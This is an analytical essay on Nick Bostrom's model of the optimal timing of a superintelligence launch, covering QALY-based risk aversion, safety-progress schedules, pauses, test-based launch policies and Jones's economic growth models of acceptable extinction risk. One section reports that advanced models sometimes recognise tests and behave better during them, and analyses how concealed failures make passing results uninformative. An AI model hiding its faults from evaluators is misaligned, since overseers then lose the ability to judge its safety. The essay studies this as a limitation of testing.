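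Bostrom uses the study to argue that life remains valuable in old age, but it can also help estimate the quality ratio. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a year of excellent health at no more than 1.09 (12/11) times a year of their present life. If good health were the only improvement after launch, the ratio for these patients would be below the critical 1.23, and discounting would reduce the accepted risk at 10% progress.

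A ratio of 2 or 10 would therefore have to come mostly from other improvements, such as wealth or new abilities. At a ratio of 10, a person with 40 ordinary years left would be just as happy with 4 years of the new life. The patients could at least remember being healthy, but nobody has lived in a transformed world and can compare it with ordinary life. If people close to a patient misjudge how much the patient values life in the hospital, their guesses about a transformed world deserve even less trust.

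The ratio might even be below 1. One commenter on the forum objected that QALYs leave out much of what people care about, including their children's happiness and living in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help with understanding, through better explanations and perhaps enhanced minds, and that most people already treat their devices as black boxes. He may be right, but people could still find the new world worse in other ways. With a 3% discount rate, under the formula, even a perfectly safe launch is not worthwhile if life afterwards is less than 56% as good as it is today, despite the 1,400 years. Without discounting, the threshold falls to 3%.

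Waiting for a possible catastrophe could also make life before launch worse. Tannira and Bettencourt discuss dread, which leads many people to choose a larger penalty soon over a smaller one later, to get it over with. With equal underlying quality, a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, dread that reduced the quality of life before launch by 10% would raise the threshold from 15.1% to 17.1%. A planner should be careful with this argument, because the prospect of a launch causes the dread, and a credible permanent ban might remove it too.

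With the 3% rate and 10% progress, misjudging the quality of later life matters most when the improvement is small. Assuming later life is twice as good rather than equally good raises the threshold by 9.6 percentage points, while assuming it is infinitely good rather than ten times as good raises it by only 1.9. Someone setting the accepted risk therefore needs a fairly good idea of whether life would be slightly better or twice as good, but can ignore whether it would be ten or a thousand times better.

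## Risk aversion over years of life

Most people would refuse a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining years and tails kills them at once. Bostrom suggests that some would still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or one more year of life. A planner who maximizes expected years of life, as in the launch model so far, would accept the bet with either addition.

A person might refuse the gamble because extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. In Bostrom's example, ten more years matter more in a life that would otherwise last 30 years than in one that would otherwise last 1,390. Each early year the person risks is then worth more than each later year they might gain, so they need better odds to accept the gamble.

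### Two utility functions

Bostrom's main version uses a function with constant relative risk aversion,

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the total of discounted QALYs from today onwards. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra QALYs lose value. (It is separate from θ, the risk aversion over consumption in models of economic growth.) At γ = 0, the planner is risk-neutral and the earlier results return.

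"Relative" means that only proportions matter. With Bostrom's medium value of γ = 0.26, a person would accept a 50% chance of immediate death only if surviving multiplied their remaining life by at least about 2.55, whether they have 10 years left or 1,000. This person would turn down a coin flip between death and doubling their remaining years, but would accept the same gamble with a 40% chance of death, which many people would consider reckless.

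The alternative is constant absolute risk aversion,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx)) / κ

With this function, the required prize depends on how much life is at stake. Bostrom sets κ at about 0.004. At that value, a person would stake 40 years of life on a coin flip for 88 years, but someone with 200 years left would refuse a coin flip for any prize, even endless life.

In both versions, the planner chooses the launch date that maximises

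p · u(x_fail) + (1 − p) · u(x_success)

Here x_fail is the ordinary life that people can expect before a failed launch, and x_success adds the life that follows a successful launch. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, never launching is worth 18.2 discounted QALYs and an immediate successful launch is worth 65.1. Without risk aversion, launching immediately is therefore as good as never launching when the risk of catastrophe is 72%. Risk aversion at γ = 0.26 lowers this break-even risk to 61%.

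### Where the values of γ come from

Bostrom takes γ from health economics, where researchers have fitted curves of the form x^α to people's choices about length of life. He says α usually falls between 0.65 and 0.85. Since γ = 1 − α, this gives his high value of 0.35 and his low value of 0.15, with 0.26 in between. He cites two studies, and the researchers asked subjects very different questions in each.

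Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, found that people value later years of life less than earlier ones. Subjects compared two options whose results depended on which of two events occurred, such as which of two diseases a patient had. One option gave 55 years of life in the first event and immediate death in the second. The other gave 45 years in the first event and some number of years in the second, and subjects named the number that made the two options equally good. That number then replaced immediate death in the next question, subjects named a new number, and so on up the scale. The steps between these numbers would be equal if every year had the same value, and would lengthen if later years were worth less.

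They chose this indirect method because people's answers to simple gambles can be misleading. In an earlier study they describe, the median patient with testicular cancer was indifferent between 4 healthy years for certain and an even chance of 10 healthy years or death. If people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, this answer implies an α of 0.76, close to Bostrom's medium value. But a patient who valued all years equally would give the same answer if they treated a 50% chance of the good outcome as 40%. A planner has good reason to copy how people value years of life, but much less reason to copy their distorted probabilities. Bleichrodt and Pinto's method gives the same curve whether or not people distort probabilities, so their finding is better evidence for diminishing value than the patients' gamble.

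The high value of γ is based on a study that didn't involve gambles. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, first asked 977 people in Spain how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years in a given state of poorer health. They then asked another 300 people to compare lives that combined poor health with full health, and tested which curve best predicted the second set of answers from the first. A power function with α = 0.65 predicted them clearly better than a straight line or an exponential curve, which is the curve that constant absolute risk aversion implies.

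*Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, a later online survey of 5,367 people, also supports a power function. The blog Healthcare Economist gives Bleichrodt's estimate of the exponent as about 0.75. However, Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues mention a 2003 study that used a framework allowing for distorted probabilities and found considerable support for valuing all years equally.

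α may also partly measure impatience. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that α can combine attitudes to risk, time preference and the diminishing value of extra years. Someone who merely discounted later years at 3% would appear to have an α of about 0.9 when comparing 5 years with 10, and about 0.63 when comparing 20 with 40. Bostrom applies a 3% discount rate and then adds γ, so he may count some impatience twice.

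### How much the accepted risk falls

Bostrom's own table of the risk at launch uses γ = 0.26, a 3% discount rate and a quality of life twice as high after launch. The last column below gives the launch threshold for a risk-neutral planner, calculated from the earlier formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% | Risk-neutral threshold |
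|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 49.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 1% | 20.0% | 47.9% | 58.1% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 20.6% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.85% |

For these values of γ, Bostrom is right that risk aversion lowers the accepted risk "somewhat" but "not dramatically". At 10% annual progress, a planner who starts from a 50% risk waits 8.4 years instead of 6.7 and launches at 20.6% instead of 24.7%. Risk aversion never cuts the accepted risk by much more than a quarter, far less than faster safety work does.

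### Why the initial risk now matters

Risk aversion makes the launch threshold rise as the planner waits, whereas without it the threshold stays the same. Each year of waiting adds to the ordinary life that people will have had even if the launch fails, so failure no longer leaves them with almost nothing. A risk-averse planner who starts from a higher risk waits longer and so accepts a slightly higher risk at launch.

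Risk aversion stops affecting the threshold after a very long wait. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, the wait is about 123 years. By then, people in the model have accumulated 18 discounted QALYs of ordinary life, and a successful launch would add less than 0.1 because almost everyone now alive would be dead. The gamble is so small relative to the total that risk aversion has almost no effect, so the threshold equals the risk-neutral 70.8%.

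The same mechanism produces some odd results at the start of the wait. In Bostrom's table of waiting times, the recommended delay for an initial risk of 20% is 3.1 days if the risk falls by 0.1% a year, and 4.2 days if it falls by 1%. Safety work barely reduces the risk in that time. The delay comes from the utility function, whose slope is infinite at zero, which makes the first moments of further life extremely valuable.

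Waiting a day adds one day of life if the launch fails and subtracts about 2.6 quality-adjusted days if it succeeds. At a 20% risk, success is four times as likely as failure. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while a day in the failure case counts more than about ten times as much as a day in the success case. With γ = 0.26, that holds for the first three days. By the same reasoning, the planner should wait about eleven minutes at a 5% risk and about one second at 1%, which the table rounds to an immediate launch.

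The same effect can produce longer delays. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, the optimal delay under the formula is about 1.7 years, just so that people can live a little longer before facing that risk. Bostrom's table shows an immediate launch in that case, probably because its row for no safety progress compares only launching now with never launching.

The experiments do not support these waits of a few days, because their questions used steps of years and could not show how people value an extra day. The waits also disappear under constant absolute risk aversion, because its utility function has a finite slope at zero.

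### What happens as γ approaches 1

The next table extends the comparison to higher values of γ. It assumes an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, with the same discount rate and quality ratio as before. The waits in the first five rows are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Attitude to risk | Wait | Risk at launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 6.7 years | 24.7% | 72% |
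| γ = 0.15 | 7.7 years | 22% | 66% |
| γ = 0.26 | 8.4 years | 20.6% | 61% |
| γ = 0.35 | 9.0 years | 19% | 56% |
| Constant absolute (κ ≈ 0.004) | 7.4 years | 22.9% | 69% |
| γ = 1 | 13.0 years | 12.8% | 0% |
| γ = 2 | 17.9 years | 7.6% | 0% |

At γ = 1, the utility function becomes the logarithm of x, which falls without limit as x approaches zero. Immediate death is then infinitely bad, so the break-even risk drops to zero, and no benefit can justify an immediate launch with even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone.

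This seemingly strong argument for caution loses most of its force after a short delay. At γ = 1, a planner facing a 1% risk that falls by 10% a year waits only about three and a half months, during which safety work lowers the risk only to 0.97%. The planner then launches because people have lived a few more months and the model no longer treats their deaths as infinitely bad. It is hard to believe that a few months of ordinary life could matter so much to whether risking everyone's death is acceptable.

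If x = 0 means dying today, a γ of 1 or more also conflicts with ordinary behaviour. It would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify even the small risk of crossing a road. People take such risks all the time for modest benefits, so γ must be below 1.

It may be better to count the years people have already lived. Bostrom's formula starts everyone at zero today, although his own example compares whole lifespans of 30 and 1,390 years. If the planner counts 30 years already lived for each person, which is about the world's median age, the risk at launch in the 10% case rises from 20.6% to 22.8% for γ = 0.26, and from 12.8% to 18.2% for γ = 1. Immediate death is no longer infinitely bad, and with γ = 0.26 the planner launches at once if the initial risk is below 22%.

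It isn't obvious whether to count years of life from today or from birth. Participants in Bleichrodt and Pinto's study were judging years still to come, which favours counting from today. But a 30-year-old who dies has lived 30 years, and if additional years are worth less because people have already had much of what they want, those 30 years should count.

### From decades to centuries

The longest life in Bleichrodt and Pinto's questions was 55 years, and the questions in the first Spanish survey were about lives of 10 years. Bostrom applies the resulting curve to lives of about 1,400 years.

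The formula applies the subjects' judgments about 55 ordinary calendar years to as many as 1,400 years of a life twice as good as today's. This extrapolation looks modest because a 3% discount rate reduces the 1,400 years to 65 discounted QALYs, not far above 55. Discounting shrinks the later centuries to almost nothing before the utility function is applied, so the result depends mostly on the discount rate and is weak evidence of how people would value a very long life.

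Without discounting, the planner needs to know the value of 2,800 QALYs, about fifty times the longest life in the experiment. Functions that look similar over a few decades differ greatly over thousands of years. With γ = 0.26, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years at the same quality. With constant absolute risk aversion and κ = 0.004, the longer life is worth less than 7 times as much, and nearly all its value comes in the first few centuries. People might tire of life after 300 years or take up projects that need 500, and the available studies can't settle which function is closer to the truth.

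This uncertainty makes a moderate difference to someone choosing only between launching now and never launching. If life after launch is no better than today's and there is no discounting, the break-even risk is about 93% with the first function and 85% with the second, compared with 97.1% for a risk-neutral planner. The uncertainty could matter much more for choosing a launch date, because of how the formula treats deaths during the wait.

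### Ordinary deaths as an average

The quantities x_fail and x_success are averages that already include each person's chance of dying before launch and, after a success, of dying later. Because the model applies the utility function after this averaging, the planner treats the launch as a gamble but ordinary mortality as a certain, gradual reduction in everyone's share of life.

This makes a death during the wait count for less than a death at launch. Suppose the prize is so large that ordinary life before launch hardly matters. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone reduces expected utility by 10%. A wait in which 10% of people die reduces the average prize by 10%, but with γ = 0.26 this lowers utility by only 7.5%. For any individual, however, both mean a 10% chance of dying before receiving the prize.

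The alternative is to apply the utility function to each person's own life and then average the results. Someone who dies three years into the wait has the utility of three years of life, and someone who survives a successful launch has the utility of however many years they go on to live. The table compares the model's results under the two methods for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, with life twice as good after launch.

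| Discount rate and utility function | Risk at launch, utility of average QALYs | Risk at launch, utility of each person's own QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, risk-neutral | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 3%, γ = 0.26 | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| 3%, κ = 0.004 | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| 0%, risk-neutral | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 0%, γ = 0.26 | 14.8% | 18.8% |
| 0%, κ = 0.004 | 1.1% | 18.3% |

With a 3% discount rate and γ = 0.26, the averaging accounts for about half of the extra caution in Bostrom's result. Without discounting, it accounts for almost all of the extra caution. Risk aversion makes dying early worse whether the cause is a failed launch or a heart attack during the wait, so the best balance between those two risks hardly changes.

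The last row is an extreme case, since Bostrom chose κ to suit totals of about 65 QALYs, but it shows how much averaging can lengthen the wait. The planner waits 36 years when utility depends on the average, compared with 9.5 years when it depends on each person's own life. During the 36-year wait, 59% of people now alive die before launch. Their deaths reduce the average value of success from 2,800 QALYs to under 1,200, but this barely lowers the planner's utility because the utility function is almost flat in that range.

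Bostrom's method can be defended as concern for humanity as a group. Ordinary deaths are spread over time and leave survivors to carry on, while a failed launch kills everyone together, which a planner might reasonably consider much worse than the same number of separate deaths. But this concern differs from an individual's reluctance to gamble with their own life, so studies of patients and survey respondents choosing for themselves don't measure it. It is also hard to fit into a strictly person-affecting view, since each person who dies loses as much in either case. Someone who wants a much safer launch on these grounds needs a separate argument for why it is worse if everyone dies together, and a way to decide how much worse.

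## Uneven safety progress, changing death rates and safety tests

The calculations so far assume that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year and that the planner can launch at any time. But nobody can yet build a superintelligent system, and researchers may learn much faster once they have one to study. Bostrom's fuller model therefore separates the time until a deployable system first exists from any deliberate pause between then and launch.

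### A burst of progress, then diminishing returns

Until a deployable system exists, researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with, and Bostrom assumes they cut the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities gradually and use it to help with the safety work. He expects rapid progress at this point, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

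He works through eight scenarios, in which a deployable system arrives after 0, 5, 10 or 20 years and the ordinary rate of progress is 5% or 10% a year. In every scenario, the burst lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and then 25% a year for one more year. The ordinary rate then returns for five years, after which progress slows permanently to 2% a year. The planner has a 3% discount rate, expects life to be twice as good after launch, and has medium risk aversion (γ = 0.26).

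To find the risk at time t, the model adds up the continuous rates, each multiplied by the time spent at that rate:

p(t) = p0 · e^(−(r1·t1 + r2·t2 + …))

The next table covers the first scenario, in which a deployable system exists today and the ordinary rate is 5% a year. Its last two columns are calculated from the formulas in Bostrom's appendices.

| Years since a deployable system appeared | Yearly fall in risk | Share of initial risk left at the end | Launch threshold |
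|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 70% | 70% | about 2% |
| 0.3 to 1.3 | 25% | 52% | 8% to 9% |
| 1.3 to 6.3 | 5% | 40% | 27% to 30% |
| After 6.3 | 2% | keeps falling | 43%, then slowly rising |

The threshold jumps each time safety progress slows, because another month of waiting then reduces the risk by less. A planner facing a 14% risk after 0.3 years should keep waiting, since the threshold is 8%. A year later, the risk is about 10% and the threshold has risen to 27%, so the planner should launch at once. This is why many of the best waits in Bostrom's table are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are the times when the rate of safety progress changes.

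The waits below are his, for the same scenario, and the risks at launch are arithmetic.

| Initial risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 years | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 40% |

When the rate of safety progress varies, a higher initial risk can raise the risk at launch without changing the wait. With a constant rate, it mostly lengthened the wait and had little effect on the risk at launch. Any initial risk between about 17% and 51% now leads to a launch after exactly 1.3 years, with a risk at launch of 9% to 27%. Two planners whose estimates of the initial risk differ within that range could therefore agree on the launch date while accepting very different risks.

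The short pauses also depend on the burst. If progress were 5% a year from the start, a planner with an initial risk of 50% would wait about 9 years instead of 1.3 and launch at a risk of about 31% instead of 26%. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a burst, but no data on its size.

### Whether to hurry towards a deployable system

Bostrom next lets the planner shorten the first period as well. If safety work goes fastest once the real system exists, building the system sooner lets that rapid progress start sooner. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system as fast as possible and then pause, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

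Suppose the initial risk is 50% and a deployable system would normally take 20 years, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. Without acceleration, a planner would pause for 11 months after the system appears and launch after almost 21 years, at a risk of about 10%. A planner who could have the system immediately would launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of 26%. The faster plan gives someone alive today a 72% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 53% under the slower plan.

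Much of that advantage comes from the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, the slower plan would be slightly better, at 76% against 73%. That rate would rise as people aged, so the two plans are probably close to equal on this measure. Discounting favours the faster plan, which brings the better life 20 years sooner.

The model also treats the burst as equally productive whether researchers have prepared for it for 20 years or not at all. If the burst depends on methods they develop beforehand, hurrying would shrink it.

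The other weak point is the assumption that the pause is safe. One commenter on Bostrom's forum post compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. In the model, all the danger from the system comes at launch, so researchers can study it for years without any chance that it escapes or is stolen. A yearly chance of such a disaster would act like a higher death rate, and would be a reason to keep the pause short or to approach it more slowly.

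### If death rates change before launch

The ordinary death rate might change around the time a deployable system appears. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, progress of 10% a year and no risk aversion, the launch threshold is 24.7%. If the death rate before launch fell from 2.5% a year to 1 in 1,400, the model's rate after a successful launch, the threshold would fall to about 11%. If the death rate doubled to 5%, the threshold would rise to about 35%.

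In the low-mortality case, launching no longer saves anyone from ageing, so the remaining 11% risk of catastrophe is acceptable only because people want a better life sooner. The acceptable risk falls to 6.5% at a discount rate of 1.5%, and to 0.3% without discounting.

Bostrom recalculates the best pauses for all eight scenarios under these changes. The table shows the pauses for the first scenario, with the risk at launch, which is again calculated by arithmetic, in brackets.

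| Death rate before launch | Discount rate | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 3% | 1.3 years (10%) | 1.3 years (26%) | 6.3 years (32%) |
| 5% a year | 3% | 6.6 months (13%) | 1.3 years (26%) | 2.6 years (39%) |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years (10%) | 6.3 years (20%) | 18.0 years (26%) |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years (9%) | 14.9 years (17%) | 33.8 years (19%) |

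Even when almost nobody is dying, a planner with a 3% discount rate and an initial catastrophe risk of 80% launches once the risk has fallen to 26%. By then safety work removes only 2% of the risk a year, which is too slow to justify waiting longer at that discount rate.

Bostrom thinks that a sudden change in mortality around this time would more likely be an increase. Advanced AI could spread biological weapons or help to start a major war, while new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But people would have a reason to wait longer as soon as they could foresee a medical breakthrough, even before it lowered the death rate. In his example, they become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, since about as many people would die during that wait as would die during a wait of less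 than ten years now.

A commenter objected that the paper treats life extension without superintelligence only as a variation on the main results and never estimates how likely it is. The objection matters most for long delays, because a cure for ageing is unlikely within a one-year pause but might have a substantial chance of arriving within 20 or 30 years. A model with a fixed death rate would then overstate the deaths caused by waiting. Bostrom agrees that such breakthroughs are more plausible if a deployable system is several decades away.

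### Launching on test results

A planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is can also test it. In Bostrom's testing model, the probability of catastrophe when the system first exists is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner at first treats all seven as equally likely. Safety work then lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

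After each result the planner updates the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. If the current probability of level i is πi and the risk at that level is ri, then

after a pass, the new πi is proportional to πi · (1 − ri)

after a fail, the new πi is proportional to πi · ri

In the first scenario, safety work lowers the planner's average estimate of the risk from 50% to 40% before the first test, which comes after about two months. A pass would lower the estimate to 24%, and a fail would raise it to 64%. These tests are weak, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. They are better at exposing very dangerous systems, which tend to fail repeatedly.

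The best plan is now a policy instead of a date. It specifies whether to launch or wait given each combination of time and test results. Bostrom finds it by working backwards from the end of a long period in steps of 0.05 years. In the first scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

He then compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same initial uncertainty but no tests.

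| Years until a deployable system exists | Ordinary progress per year | Wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
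| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The average risk at launch runs from 4.2% to 22.9% without tests and from 4.2% to 20.6% with them. Testing lowers the risk in four scenarios, leaves it unchanged in two and raises it in two. The largest rise, from 15.4% to 16.9%, happens because systems that pass let the planner launch about two years earlier on average. The planner is still better off, since fewer people die during the wait. Tests may therefore not make a launch safer, because some of their benefit may go into launching sooner.

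Testing raises expected utility by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Bostrom warns against drawing strong conclusions from these small gains, because he assumed infrequent and insensitive tests, and real tests would also help researchers decide what to work on next.

The waits without tests don't fit the planner described earlier. When there are no tests, only the average of the seven initial risks matters, and it is 50%. The first two waits should therefore be 1.3 and 4.1 years, as they were for a known risk of 50%, but they are given as 3.9 and 6.3. All eight figures match a planner with a 3% discount rate, no risk aversion and no expectation of a better life after launch, so Bostrom probably used simpler settings here than his appendix describes. If both columns use the same settings, the comparison still shows the effect of testing, but his usual planner would accept more risk than these figures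 imply.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

The calculation assumes that a dangerous system fails tests as often as its risk implies. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that some advanced models can often recognize when they are being tested, and sometimes behave better when they do. If a misaligned superintelligence reliably recognized tests and behaved well during them, it would pass every one, so the planner would learn nothing from a pass.

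Suppose that in the first scenario a system passes its first two tests and the planner launches after 1.3 years. The planner would feel equally safe however well the tests work. If they work as assumed, the estimated risk at launch is about 11%. If dangerous systems conceal half of the failures they would otherwise show, the risk is about 19%. If the system would have passed however dangerous it was, the risk is 26%, the same as without any tests.

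A failed test is still informative, because a system that hides its faults has no reason to fail on purpose. Passes should therefore get less weight while fails keep their full weight, which means longer waits than in Bostrom's table. Better ways to inspect a system's internals might restore some of the value of a pass. As Bostrom points out, even reliable tests are useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

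### How fast safety improves

The yearly falls of 5%, 10%, 25% and 70% are Bostrom's illustrations. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there is no record of failures to calculate a trend from.

In the launch model, the rate of safety progress is how quickly work reduces the danger from a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Researchers can measure how often present systems misbehave in tests, but a falling failure rate is only indirect evidence of that progress. The systems may have become better at recognising the tests, and experience with weaker systems may be a poor guide to more powerful ones. Researchers could also be making each generation safer in familiar ways while the greater capabilities of the next one bring new dangers. One commenter argued that nobody has any idea how to align or control a superintelligence, which would mean a rate close to zero until somebody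 has a new idea.

### What a pause of a year or two is worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, to gain an extra year or two. How much this would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends almost entirely on how fast safety work progresses. Over two years, a 20% risk would fall to about 16% if safety work cut it by a tenth each year, and to 5% if safety work halved it each year.

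The next table extends the comparison to other rates by arithmetic alone. It uses the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, without discounting. Launching immediately at a 20% risk would give 1,120 expected years.

| Safety progress | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Expected years gained by a 1-year pause | Expected years gained by a 2-year pause |
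|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 19.8% | 19.6% | −5 | −10 |
| 10% a year | 18% | 16.2% | 20 | 37 |
| 50% a year | 10% | 5% | 131 | 191 |
| Burst, then 5% a year | 11.4% | 10.1% | 112 | 121 |

About 124 million people would die of ordinary causes during a two-year pause. For people now alive, the pause is still worthwhile if safety work removes more than about 3% of the risk a year. If the death rate is instead a constant 2.5%, safety work must remove about 10% of the risk a year to break even. Adding a 3% discount rate and assuming life is twice as good after launch raises this to 16.5%. Someone who expects safety work to remove around 10% of the risk a year could therefore support or oppose the pause, depending on which death rate and discount rate they use.

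The bottom row is for a pause that begins when a deployable system first exists, and almost all of its benefit comes in the first year. The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. In Bostrom's scenarios, the first 1.3 years after that date remove 48% of the risk, while 1.3 years of earlier work, at 5% a year, remove only 6%. He adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more.

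A pause can also increase the danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development is on hold, progress afterwards could be sudden and harder to control, a problem known as overhang. If safety work cuts risk by 10% a year, two years of it lower a 20% risk to 16.2%. An overhang that raised the remaining risk by a quarter would cancel that benefit.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban. In his model, people now alive would then lose nearly all of their expected years. For the two-year pause in the table, a 3% chance of a permanent ban would cancel the gain if safety progress is 10% a year. At 50% a year, it would take a 15% chance.

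## Accepted risk in models of economic growth

Bostrom measures the benefit of a launch mainly in years of life, and uses an illustrative quality ratio for everything else that superintelligence might bring. Economists usually start with wealth instead. In their models, AI makes consumption grow faster but might kill everyone, and a planner decides how much risk the extra consumption is worth. Depending on the assumptions, the extinction risk the planner accepts ranges from near certainty to less than one in 80,000.

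### Why wealth has a limited value

Consumption, written c, is what a person spends on goods and services in a year. Most of these models use the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

or u(c) = ū + ln c when θ = 1. The parameter θ is risk aversion over consumption, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings add only a finite amount. For any θ above 1, utility can never exceed the ceiling ū.

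Death has a utility of zero, so the constant ū also determines how good it is to be alive. The economist Charles Jones sets ū from American data in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). He values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio, v, rises as people grow richer.

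With v = 6 and θ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better. A person with these preferences, whose consumption would otherwise stay the same, would refuse unlimited wealth if it came with more than a one-in-seven chance of death. In Bostrom's model, wealth alone could never raise the quality ratio above 1.17, or above 1.33 if θ is 1.5. His illustrative ratios of 2 and 10 would require gains from something besides wealth.

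The ceiling may be too low, however. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden 2024) mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and devices to buy. If superintelligence invents goods that no money can buy today, the ceiling will rise.

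### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

In Jones's first model, society can switch an AI on and later switch it off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g of 10% a year, and there is a constant yearly risk δ that everyone dies. After T years the planner switches it off, and the survivors keep their new standard of living for good. For simplicity, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so the planner chooses T to maximise

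e^(−δT) · u(c0 · e^(gT))

Running the AI for another year adds g to consumption, in proportional terms, and brings a probability δ of losing lives worth v times consumption. The planner therefore stops when

v(c) = g/δ

The discount rate and population size cancel out because they affect the gain and the loss equally. With a yearly risk of 1%, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

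| θ | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

At θ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. At θ = 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of θ, because g/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The planner switches it on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the rates of 1% and 2%, so even a planner who is sure that θ is 1 can't tell from this model whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or none.

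The model suits a technology that people can stop using while keeping what they gained from it. If they couldn't switch off a misaligned superintelligence, they would face a single gamble instead.

Jones also assumes that growth stops when the AI is turned off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is off, which makes turning it off more attractive. With θ just above 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%.

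Houlden then lets society pause before switching the AI on, so that safety work can reduce the yearly risk. The AI is assumed to raise growth to 30%, and the risk starts at 1% a year. A six-month pause that cuts the risk to 0.95% or 0.9% is worthwhile only if θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. When the planner can choose the length of the pause, the best choices include 5 years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. The planner then runs the safer AI for longer, so the total risk falls by less than the yearly risk does.

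In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in the table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in more cases, so the post's original conclusion that pausing makes sense only with a low θ or a low discount rate is unreliable.

### A single gamble, with and without longer lives

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year. Adopting it brings a one-time risk of immediate extinction, followed by much faster growth if humanity survives. The highest acceptable risk is

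1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with safe AI)

Jones calculates a break-even risk, like Bostrom's 97%, for growth of 10% a year and for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
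|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
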